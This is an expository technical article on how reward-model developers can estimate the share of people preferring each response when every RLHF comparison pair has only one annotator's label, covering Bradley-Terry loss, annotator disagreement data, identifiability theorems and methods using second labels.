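# Estimating preference distributions when each response pair has been judged only once

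## One judgment per pair and the distribution it leaves out

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and a language model then learns to write responses that score highly. In most datasets, only one person has judged each pair. The judgment records that person's choice but not the share of people who would have chosen the same way, which on matters of taste or values could be anything from a bare majority to everyone.

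The procedure took its familiar form at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank a language model's outputs. They trained a reward model on the rankings and used its scores to train the language model further. They acknowledged that the resulting model reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

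### A label and its loss

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of annotators disagreeing over response length. The pair comes from MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons, and the prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste.

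A response pair is a prompt with two candidate responses. If one annotator picks the shorter response and nobody else judges the pair, the dataset holds a single label for it. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Binary* that this is the conventional arrangement.

To learn from such labels, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two rewards:

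P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The training loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Say the reward model gives the short necklace answer 1.2 and the long one 0.8. The reward gap is 0.4, so the predicted probability of "short" is 0.60. Because the annotator picked the short answer, the loss is 0.51; it would have been 0.91 if they had picked the long one. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the total loss over all pairs. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that such rewards are comparable only among responses to the same prompt.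 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes minimizing this loss as the most common objective for reward models.

### The preference share

The quantity that a single label leaves out has an exact definition. Fix a population of people. The preference share of a pair, written p*, is the probability that a person drawn at random from that population prefers the first response. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, write it as

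p*(x, A, B) = Pr[person i prefers A to B given prompt x], with i drawn uniformly from the population

If 55 of every 100 people would pick the short necklace answer, its share, p*, is 0.55. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single label as one draw from the same population. Here, the label would be "short" with probability 0.55 and "long" with probability 0.45. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that p* equals the logistic function of the reward gap between the two answers. A share of 0.55 then corresponds to a gap of 0.20, a share of 0.99 to a gap of 4.6, and unanimity to an infinite gap.

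An estimated preference share is meaningful only for a specified population. HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, used only annotators based in the United States, so any share estimated from it describes their preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where the sample should mirror the people whose views one wants to measure. It is harder to say how much the choice of annotators matters. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. If crowdworkers in general and experts in general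 are each split 50/50 on a pair, two crowdworkers who happen to agree and two experts who happen to agree will name opposite winners half the time.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That sample is small, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares scores that the same annotator gave to closely similar items in two larger datasets, and it describes gaps of 15 points or more as routine for the typical annotator. Halpern and colleagues define p* as if each person had one fixed preference per pair. If people waver, the share is better read as an average over both people and occasions.

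Careless labelling also distorts the data. Liu and colleagues model an inattentive annotator as flipping a coin. If a fraction c of labels is careless and p* is the true share of people who prefer the first response, a label favours that response with probability (1 − c)p* + c/2. When p* is 0.90 and c is 0.20, this probability is 0.82, so the labels make the population look more divided than it is.

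### A close call and a unanimous verdict look the same

Preferences on the necklace pair split 55/45. In a second, hypothetical pair, one response adds up a bill correctly, the other gets it wrong, and everyone prefers the correct sum. A single annotator judges each pair, picking the short answer in the first and the correct sum in the second. Both records then contain only a winner and a loser.

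The loss treats them alike too. If the whole population had judged the necklace pair, the average loss at reward gap g would be

−0.55 log σ(g) − 0.45 log σ(−g)

and its minimum lies at σ(g) = 0.55, a modest gap of 0.20. With one label the loss is just −log σ(g), which keeps falling for as long as g grows. Taken alone, the necklace label pulls towards an infinite gap exactly as the arithmetic label does. Only labels on other, similar pairs can hold the gap down, and how well they do so depends on assumptions about what counts as similar.

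The language model is trained on this gap. If the gap is large, training rewards the model as much for pleasing 55% of people as for pleasing all of them, and gives it no incentive to keep writing the kind of answer that the other 45% wanted. Halpern and colleagues call this result preference collapse, in which training amplifies majority views and responses lose their variety.

Some developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer the response they chose. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators rated each choice on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/ unsure", and Meta used the ratings to require a larger reward gap on pairs with stronger preferences. The ratings are some guide to the share of people who would prefer each response, since Meta also found that annotators agreed more often on those pairs. But the strength of one person's preference is different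 from the share of people who hold it. An annotator in a hurry may find the short necklace answer significantly better even though nearly half the population would choose the long one.

### Share, spread and groups

"Preference distribution" can mean three things, which are often confused. It can mean the share of people who prefer each response in a pair, such as 55% for the short answer and 45% for the long one. It can mean the spread of rewards that different people would give a single response, as when a long answer about necklaces earns a 5 from an anxious gift-buyer and a 2 from someone who wanted a quick reply. Or it can mean the division of a population into groups with consistent tastes, such as people who prefer brevity and people who prefer detail.

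None of these determines the others. If some people give high marks to everything and others give low marks to everything, both necklace answers will show a wide spread of rewards, even if everyone agrees on which is better. Similarly, the shares don't determine what groups exist. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short necklace answer and 60% prefer the shorter of two recipes. These may be the same people, who form a group that prefers brevity. Or only 20% may choose the short response both times, while 40% want brevity only about necklaces and another 40% only about recipes. The shares are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues show that this holds generally, since infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same set of shares.

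The methods for recovering a missing distribution therefore have different targets:

| Method | What it estimates |
| --- | --- |
| Pooling single labels across many pairs | The share |
| Simulated annotators (language models that vote in place of people) | The share |
| Repeated labels (several people judge the same pair) | The share |
| Distributional reward models (a range of rewards per response) | The spread, from which a share follows |
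| Clustering annotators | The groups |

Halpern and colleagues' own method spans more than one row of the table. They fit a small set of reward functions so that the fraction of functions favouring a response matches the share of people favouring it. The set resembles a list of groups, but they do not claim that the functions correspond to real groups.

### Why datasets stop at one label

The most obvious reason to collect only one judgment per pair is cost. HelpSteer had one annotator per response. For its successor, HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues raised the minimum to three, which took them from 200 annotators to about 1,000, and they ended with 10,681 prompts. Padmakumar and colleagues call the cost of re-annotating existing datasets prohibitive. A budget of 100,000 judgments covers 100,000 pairs once or 25,000 pairs four times. Even with four judgments per pair, if 55% of annotators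 would prefer one response, the estimate of that share has a standard error of about 25 percentage points.

Developers also want variety in their prompts. Meta collected more than a million comparisons by having annotators write a prompt and then choose between two responses to it. *Llama 2* gives prompt diversity as the main reason for asking for a simple choice over more elaborate formats. The same reasoning favours single labels, though the paper does not make that argument, because every repeat judgment takes effort that could have gone to a new prompt. Anthropic's crowdworkers also made up their requests as they went, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data. When annotators write their own prompts, a second opinion has to come from someone who did not write the prompt.

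Repeated labels are scarce. *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons in OpenAI's dataset of Reddit post summaries. When Halpern and colleagues kept only the pairs with at least two labels, they had 3,217 left. PRISM was built to capture differences between people, but it assigns each conversation to one participant, so, as Jha notes, no two people rate the same item.

### How often annotators disagree

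Early RLHF papers reported average agreement. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement for its comparisons, which it calls poor. The same average can come from very different distributions of the share of annotators who prefer a given response. If every pair split 84/16, two random annotators would agree about 73% of the time. They would agree about as often if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest.

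Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets instead of relying on averages. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could rate one response as slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed on which response was better, unless every annotator gave a tie or a slight preference.

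By that standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. On a stricter test, which requires annotators to significantly prefer opposite responses, the figures are 11% and 15%. Agreement was low in both datasets, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

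Wang and colleagues filtered much of the disagreement out of the public release of HelpSteer2. When the first three annotators disagreed widely, they added two more and kept the three annotations that agreed most. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining scores were still too far apart. Together with clearer guidelines, these steps raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.791. This filtering made sense given that they regarded disagreement mainly as noise, though they acknowledged that some of it reflects individual preference. Estimating the share of annotators who prefer each response requires the annotations they removed.

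The 39% and 24% are shares of four-person panels, and a panel that small gives only a rough estimate of how the population splits. Ignoring ties, a pair that splits 90/10 in the population will show at least one dissenter in 34% of panels, and a pair that splits 55/45 will look unanimous in 13% of them. The figures therefore show that disagreement is common, but not how many pairs are close to even.

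Zhang and colleagues used 100 diverging pairs per dataset to develop a list of ten causes of annotator disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check the list. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
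| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and mistakes | 14% | 24% |

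Length, the issue in the necklace pair, is the most frequent cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that most reflect individual taste rather than annotator error. The samples are small and the three labelers agreed only moderately on causes (kappa just under 0.6), so individual percentages are imprecise, but style is still clearly a more common cause than error. The refusal rows depend heavily on the prompts, since MultiPref includes requests written to provoke harmful answers, while HelpSteer2 draws mostly on conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

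Some of the disagreement listed under taste in the table may be indecision. A researcher who reads a pair can see that the answers differ in length, but not whether the dissenter would dissent again next week. In the one small test above, people repeated their own choice only about two times in three. The practical consequence for training a reward model is similar either way, since in neither case is there a correct label that the dissenter missed.

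### Four ways to supply the missing share

Some researchers would pool single judgments, arguing that a reward model trained on enough of them can learn how often people choose each kind of response, even though each pair has only one label. Zhang and colleagues, among others, model the reward as a distribution. They argue that one number per response cannot represent disagreement, so the model should also learn how widely opinions of a response vary. Padmakumar and colleagues propose that sampling a language model several times can substitute for additional human annotators. Others believe that only human judgments can show how people's preferences differ, and that developers should buy repeated judgments on as many pairs as the budget allows.

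## What single judgments can and cannot determine

Suppose a dataset contains many response pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response, and only one annotator has judged each pair. The annotators chose the longer response 70% of the time. Two very different populations could have produced these labels.

In world 1, people split 70/30 in favour of the longer response on every pair. In world 2, everyone agrees on every pair, preferring the longer response on 70% of pairs and the shorter one on the other 30%, and a developer cannot observe anything that distinguishes these two kinds of pair.

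In both worlds, a single label favours the longer response with probability 0.70. In world 1, this is the chance that the annotator belongs to the majority, and in world 2 it is the chance that the pair is one in which the longer response is preferred. The labels are also independent of each other in both worlds, so any set of labels is equally probable in either world and provides no evidence for one over the other. A larger dataset would allow a more precise estimate of the 70% but still could not distinguish the two worlds.

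A reward model trained on these labels would learn to predict 0.70 for every pair, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. That prediction is calibrated in both worlds, since 70% of the labels favour the longer response. It is also correct for every pair in world 1, but in world 2 it is 30 points too low on most pairs and 70 points too high on the rest. A developer in world 1 has to decide what to do for a minority of 30%. In world 2 there is no minority to serve, and the developer needs a model that distinguishes pairs where people prefer the longer response from pairs where they prefer the shorter one.

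### What a second judgment adds

Suppose a second annotator, drawn independently from the same population, also judges every pair. In world 1, both annotators choose the longer response with probability 0.49 and the shorter with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. In world 2, they always agree. Ten pairs would almost always be enough to distinguish the two worlds, because the chance that the annotators agree on all ten in world 1 is about 0.4%.

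The same reasoning works for any population. On a pair with share p*, two independent annotators disagree with probability 2p*(1 − p*). Averaged over pairs, this becomes

P(disagree) = 2E[p*(1 − p*)]

Write m for the average share, which single labels do determine (0.70 here). Since E[p*²] = m² + Var(p*), the formula can be rearranged as

P(disagree) = 2m(1 − m) − 2Var(p*)

The term 2m(1 − m) is 0.42 in both worlds. The worlds differ in Var(p*), the variance of the share from pair to pair, which is 0 in world 1 and 0.21 in world 2. Single labels cannot determine this variance, but it can be measured with a second label on the same pairs.

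Two labels per pair still don't determine the whole distribution of shares. An 84/16 split on every pair can produce the same 73% agreement as a mix of unanimous and evenly split pairs. Adding a third annotator and counting only unanimous panels doesn't help, because p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p), so the unanimity rate depends on the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, which two-label agreement already gives. Panels of four could distinguish the two cases, since they would be unanimous on about 50% of pairs under the uniform split and 52% under the mix.

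### Why more pairs are no substitute

World 2 assumes that nothing observable separates the pairs, but real response pairs come with text that might well separate them. With unlimited data, every pair would recur many times and its share would be identifiable, which means the distribution of the observable data would determine it uniquely. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats this share, the probability of preferring one response to another given the prompt, as the fundamental object that comparison data encode. But real datasets are finite, and their pairs do not recur.

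Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, examines what one can infer from binary labels without assuming anything about how their probabilities depend on the inputs. Given n inputs with one label each, the goal is an interval for the probability behind the label of a new input. Here the input is the text of a response pair, the label is one annotator's choice, and the probability is the share p*. A 90% interval is valid without assumptions if it contains p* for at least 90% of new pairs, however shares depend on the text. To model inputs that never repeat, Barber considers distributions in which no single input has positive probability.

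Under these conditions, a valid 90% interval for the share must also contain the new label itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The argument is the same as in the two-worlds example. For any population, we can imagine a substitute in which everyone agrees on each pair, with the verdict fixed in advance by tossing a coin weighted by p*. With one label per pair, the two populations generate the same data, so any procedure returns the same intervals for both. In the substitute, the share always equals the label, so an interval that contains the share at least 90% of the time must contain the label just as often.

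Barber also calculates how long such intervals must be on average. If every pair has the same share, valid 90% intervals have an average length of at least 0.90 when that share is 50%, 0.83 when it is 70% and 0.50 when it is 90%. Intervals that long are close to useless on a scale from 0 to 1. They can be short only near unanimity, where the minimum average length is 0.05 at a share of 99%. The bound doesn't depend on sample size, so collecting more single labels cannot bring the average length below these minimums, and a developer in world 1 can never rule out world 2.

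This result is strong because it holds even under a weak requirement. The interval only has to be right for 90% of new pairs on average, and may be badly wrong on some kinds of pair. Barber also constructs a procedure whose intervals approach the minimum length whenever the shares can be estimated at all, so the bound cannot be improved much.

### How many repeats it takes

Barber's theorem covers inputs that never repeat. If there were only ten possible response pairs, 100,000 labels would give about 10,000 per pair, and the shares would be easy to estimate. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies cases between these two extremes.

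They measure the variety of the inputs by an effective number M, the smallest number of distinct inputs that together account for most of the probability. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the average length of a valid interval. It is a constant, which depends on how noisy the labels are and how much coverage one demands, multiplied by

min{ M^(1/4) / n^(1/2), 1 }

If M is much smaller than n², intervals can in principle shrink as the dataset grows. Once M reaches about n², they stop shrinking, and Barber's earlier result applies in full.

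The n² arises as in the birthday problem. There are about n²/2 ways to choose two of n labels. If M inputs are equally common, any two labels concern the same input with probability 1/M, so the dataset should contain about n²/(2M) such matches. When M is well above n², it probably contains none.

For a dataset of 100,000 response pairs drawn at random, n² is 10 billion.

| Distinct pairs that could be drawn (M) | Expected coincidences | M^(1/4) / n^(1/2) |
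| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 thousand | 500,000 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 100 million | 50 | 0.32 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the rate at which the minimum changes, not the width of an actual interval, but it shows where the boundary is. Chat data almost certainly fall beyond it. Even 20,000 equally common prompts with 1,000 equally likely responses each give about 10 billion possible pairs, and a language model can write far more than 1,000 different hundred-word answers to the same question.

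Lee and Barber assume that inputs are drawn at random, so some appear twice by chance. If a developer instead assigns each pair to exactly one annotator, there are no repeated judgments to learn from, even if M is small.

Their own procedure for building intervals shows why the repeats matter so much. It starts with any predictor, such as a neural network fitted to half of the data. In the other half, it looks for inputs with at least two labels. Take an input with two labels, y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0, and a predicted share p̂. For such an input, Lee and Barber's error estimate simplifies to

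(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)

Because the two labels are independent, the expected value of this product is (p* − p̂)², the squared error of the prediction. With p̂ = 0.70, the product averages 0 in world 1 and 0.21 in world 2. Two labels per pair are therefore enough to estimate the average squared error of the predictions, even though p* is never observed.

The procedure then extends this error estimate from the repeated inputs to the rest, so intervals can become narrow even when M is larger than n and most possible inputs never appear in the data. A few thousand repeats would be enough to check a good predictor.

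Developers can generate as many unlabelled response pairs as they like, but these do not make up for missing labels. Lee and Barber show that even knowing exactly which pairs occur and how often does not lower the bound, because the uncertainty that matters is about how people would judge the pairs.

### What assumptions buy

A reward model can still estimate shares well. Both theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every possible relation between text and preferences, including one in which changing a comma turns unanimous approval into unanimous rejection. Few people believe preferences behave that way. A developer who assumes that similar pairs have similar shares can treat the labels on those pairs as if they were repeated labels on one pair.

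How much this helps depends on how many ways pairs can differ. If the inputs have d dimensions and the share changes at a bounded rate between neighbours, the best possible error with n labels shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), a standard result that Barber cites in a more general form. For 100,000 labels, that factor is 0.06 with two dimensions, 0.38 with ten and 0.80 with fifty. The right d for text is unclear. The optimistic view is that it is small, because people's choices depend on a handful of features, such as length, format and accuracy, that a pretrained language model already represents.

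The developer also has to know beforehand how smooth the relation is. Barber reviews results showing that an interval cannot adapt to unknown smoothness if it must be valid at one given input. It can adapt within a limited range if it only has to be valid at most inputs.

A parametric model such as Bradley-Terry makes a more specific assumption, that the true shares belong to its family of distributions. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, training a Bradley-Terry model finds the member of that family closest to the true shares, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (the extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities). That member matches the true shares if the assumption is right, but otherwise more data only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong answer.

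Even if the Bradley-Terry formula is true, it cannot supply the missing shares by itself, because fitting it to a single label pushes the estimated reward gap between the two responses towards infinity. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that a penalty on large rewards keeps the estimates finite. But if every response appears in only one pair and has its own free reward, the penalty makes all the gaps the same size, by symmetry. Any difference in gap size between the necklace pair and the arithmetic pair must come from other pairs that the reward model treats as similar.

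Further single labels can allow a developer to refute world 1, but not world 2. Suppose the pairs in world 2 are of two kinds, how-to questions on which everyone wants the longer response and yes/no questions on which everyone wants the shorter one. A model that learns this difference will predict held-out labels almost perfectly, and its average log loss will fall from 0.61 towards 0, which would refute world 1.

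Suppose a model predicts a share of 0.90 for half of the pairs and 0.50 for the other half, and both figures match the held-out labels. The variance of the share is then at least 0.04, and two annotators would agree on at least 66% of pairs instead of 58%. They might even agree on all of them, because the pairs with a predicted share of 0.50 could be a mixture of unanimous verdicts that the model does not separate. Single labels can therefore show that shares vary by at least a certain amount, but not that the remaining disagreement is real, since an untried feature might still account for it.

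### Training a model on two answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to train models using second labels. It begins with a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads for a coin. The model might have learned that the coin is fair, or it might be averaging over coins with opposite biases that it can't tell apart. Its prediction is calibrated in both cases.

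Their solution is to train the model on two independent answers to each question and have it predict both. They compare this to letting a student peek at someone else's answer, which doesn't help a student who already knows the material. Likewise, if a model has the right share of annotators preferring each response in a pair, seeing one annotator's choice doesn't help it predict the next one's. If the model has treated pairs with different shares as the same, the first choice is evidence about which kind of pair this is.

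For a choice between a longer and a shorter response, the model outputs a probability for each of the four combinations of two answers. These imply a probability that one annotator picks the longer response, p̂(long), and a probability that a second annotator does so given that the first did, p̂(long | long). Johnson and colleagues compute

V = p̂(long) × [p̂(long | long) − p̂(long)]

In world 1, p̂(long | long) is 0.70, the same as p̂(long), so V is 0. In world 2, p̂(long | long) is 1, so V is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. These values are the average squared errors of predicting 0.70 in each world. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated when it predicts pairs of answers, V always equals the average squared distance between its predicted share and the true one, among inputs to which it gives the same output. The second labels are needed only for training. Afterwards, the model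 can estimate its own error on a new response pair that nobody has judged.

V also gives an interval around each prediction. For any β between 0 and 1, the true share is more than √(V/β) away from the prediction in at most a fraction β of cases. These intervals are wide: when V is 0.01 (a typical error of 10 points), the 95% interval extends 45 points in each direction. Narrowing it to 10 points in each direction would require a V of 0.0005 (a typical error of about 2 points). V is therefore more useful for judging which predictions to trust than for putting tight bounds on each one.

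Because a model may be badly calibrated, Johnson and colleagues add a correction for binary labels that makes no assumptions about the model or the shares. On held-out inputs with two labels each, it computes the product (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂), as in Lee and Barber's procedure, to check whether the reported errors are large enough. Barber's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to data with one label per input. The correction needs a lot of data to be precise, and their illustration uses a million inputs with two labels each.

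They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the true shares are known quite accurately. They first trained their networks on a larger set of photographs with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H using two random labels at a time, and measured errors on the other half. A harder version of the task added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its own average squared error with its actual error, both summed over classes.

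| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported (harder task) | Actual (harder task) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, a network with its own uncertainty estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained to predict two answers | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble result matters most for preference data, because researchers often gauge uncertainty by training several models and seeing how much they differ. On the harder task, the ensemble's errors almost tripled while its own estimate of its error stayed the same. All eight networks missed the same things, so they agreed. The ensemble was trained on the same labels as the paired model, but as separate examples, with no indication of which two belonged to the same photograph.

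Johnson and colleagues ran experiments with the photographs, statements about the digits of π, and a simple navigation game, but not with preferences between responses. Some of the image models overfitted and produced impossible negative squared errors until the team added a penalty for negative values. The mathematics still applies directly to response pairs if the two judgments come from people drawn independently from the same population.

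### What a known share leaves open

Even if a developer knew what share of people would choose each response in every pair, they would not know why people chose as they did. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) lists three populations that would each split 50/50 on a forced choice. People might have firm and opposite preferences. They might all waver, each answering differently from one day to the next. Or they might have no preference and pick at random because the form has no option for saying so. Anonymous binary labels are not enough to distinguish these populations, even with unlimited labels on the same pair.

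To separate firm preferences from wavering, one has to ask the same person twice. Saravanan and colleagues derive a simple formula for this:

P(two people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2

Here τ measures lasting differences between people, from 0 when there are none to 1 when the population is split evenly into two groups with firm, opposite preferences. On the necklace pair, which splits 55/45, two people disagree 49.5% of the time. If nobody ever changed their mind, τ would be 0.99. If people instead reversed their choices 32% of the time, as the ten participants did when they judged pairs again after three days, τ would be 0.35, and only about a third of the variance in the labels would come from lasting differences. The 0.35 is an illustration, since the ten participants judged other pairs, but it shows how much of an apparent division could be indecision.

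Indifference requires a different fix, such as letting annotators declare a tie or decline to choose, as MultiPref did. Saravanan and colleagues prove that telling all three populations apart requires both an option to abstain and repeated judgments by the same person. They tested their theory only on simulated data with 512 anonymous labels per pair in addition to the repeated judgments, far more than a dataset with one label per pair provides.

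Who should give the second judgment depends on what is being estimated. A second judgment from a different annotator shows how much the share of people who prefer one response varies between pairs, while one from the same annotator shows how much people have lasting differences in preference on the same pair.

### Recovering hidden groups

Developers who want to serve several groups of people need to know which preferences go together, as well as the share of people who hold each one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof that anonymous binary choices do not generally determine which preferences go together.

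They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length and its formality, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with those weights. Now suppose that half of the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. Whatever pair one shows them, the probability that a randomly drawn person picks the first response is

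½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½

where z is the reward gap for someone in the first half. It makes no difference whether the two halves hold their tastes passionately or barely at all. Every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot determine even the average reward across people. Suppose the reward gap between the first and second responses is 4 for half of the people and −1 for the other half. The average gap is 1.5, and about 63% of judgments favour the first response. If everyone had a gap of 0.51, the share would be the same, but the average would be a third as large. Reward models that give each response a Gaussian distribution of rewards have a similar ambiguity, since different centres and widths can produce the same shares.

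Exactly opposite tastes are unusual, though, and the shares reveal more about most populations with only two groups. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers two groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model on the same five or more items. It proves that the shares on all pairs of items determine both sets of rewards and the sizes of the groups, except in special cases that have probability zero. The requirement of five items is plausible because five items give ten shares for nine unknowns, while four items give only six shares for seven unknowns. The theorem assumes that the exact share for every pair is known, and single labels don't provide this. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* notes that many other cases are still open.

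Showing each annotator three responses instead of two can distinguish disagreement from indifference. Suppose the necklace question has a brief, a medium and a long answer, and half of the people have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for them, while the other half have −2, 0 and 2. These people split 50/50 on any two of the answers, just as indifferent people would. But when they pick a favourite out of all three, 44% choose the brief answer, 44% the long one and only 12% the medium one, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Picking a favourite out of three amounts to two comparisons by the same person, while anonymous pairs don't show which comparisons came from the same person.

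A 2012 theorem by Fox and other econometricians, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate, shows that choices from infinitely many people determine the full distribution of weights in the population, even if each person chooses only once among three or more options. The theorem requires that extreme weights not be too common, that the options vary enough in their features, and that people's tastes be independent of the options they see. The last condition is easy to violate. Meta's and Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts, and someone who likes long technical answers probably asks different questions from someone who doesn't.

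The theorem also relies on rewards that are linear in known features. Chidambaram and colleagues leave other kinds of reward as an open question.

In theory, choices among three phrases make groups with different preferences identifiable, but finding those groups from one choice per person is still hard. One simulation used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice, from either two or three phrases. An algorithm then alternated between guessing each person's personality and training a language model for each group. With three-way choices, the resulting models correctly predicted the preferences of the two opposed personalities 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% for two-way choices. Models trained on the true personalities reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, three-way choices gave slightly worse results than two-way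 choices, 63% against 65%.

Full rankings carry more information than single judgments. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* cites a result that, when each person ranks every item, ten items are enough to recover up to 24 groups, apart from exceptional cases. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), which covers the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, warns that such exceptions call for care in interpreting the groups an algorithm finds.

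Developers can also keep binary choices and record who made them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights are identifiable from their own choices if they judge enough varied pairs. However, the number of judgments needed from each person grows with the number of features in the reward model, and the researchers expect it to be very high for a modern reward model.

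## Learning the preference share by pooling single judgments

Ordinary reward model training may be enough for a developer who wants to know what share of people prefer each response, but not which groups they belong to. Each pair has only one label, but the model is trained on thousands of similar pairs, and their labels can substitute for repeated judgments of the same pair.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 questions about gifts, each with a short and a long answer, and for each question 55% of people prefer the short one. One annotator judges each pair, and about 550 labels favour the short answer. A reward model that treats these pairs alike will predict a share close to 0.55. The standard error of this estimate is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 25 for an estimate from four judgments of a single pair.

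Real pairs differ, so suppose the true shares vary around 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The pooled prediction is then off by about 10 points on a typical pair. Asking ten people about every pair and averaging their answers separately for each pair would take ten times as many judgments and give a larger error of about 16 points. Pooling does badly only if the model groups pairs whose true shares are very different. Barber's theorem means that nobody can rule this out without assumptions, but pooling needs only the assumption that every reward model already makes, that similar pairs have similar shares.

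### Why the loss favours the true share

The argument also depends on scoring the model with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Log loss, the usual loss for reward models, is one example.

Take a pair with preference share p*, and let the model predict p. The label favours the first response with probability p*, so the expected log loss is

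L(p) = −p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p)

and its derivative is

L′(p) = (p − p*) / (p(1 − p))

The derivative is negative when p is below p* and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at p = p*.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction and the label y, which is 1 or 0. Its expected value is

E[(p − y)²] = (p − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)

The second term does not depend on the prediction, so the minimum is again at p*. Neither proof needs a second label on the same pair.

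Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share p corresponds to a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). If 80% of people prefer the first response, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap should be ln 4, about 1.39.

Some common training targets lack this property. If a model earns one point for naming the response the annotator chose and nothing otherwise, its best strategy is to name the majority's favourite with full confidence, whether the majority is 55% or 99%. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), models trained on such a reward should become overconfident. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) similarly argues that language models trained on tasks with checkable answers learn to predict the majority label.

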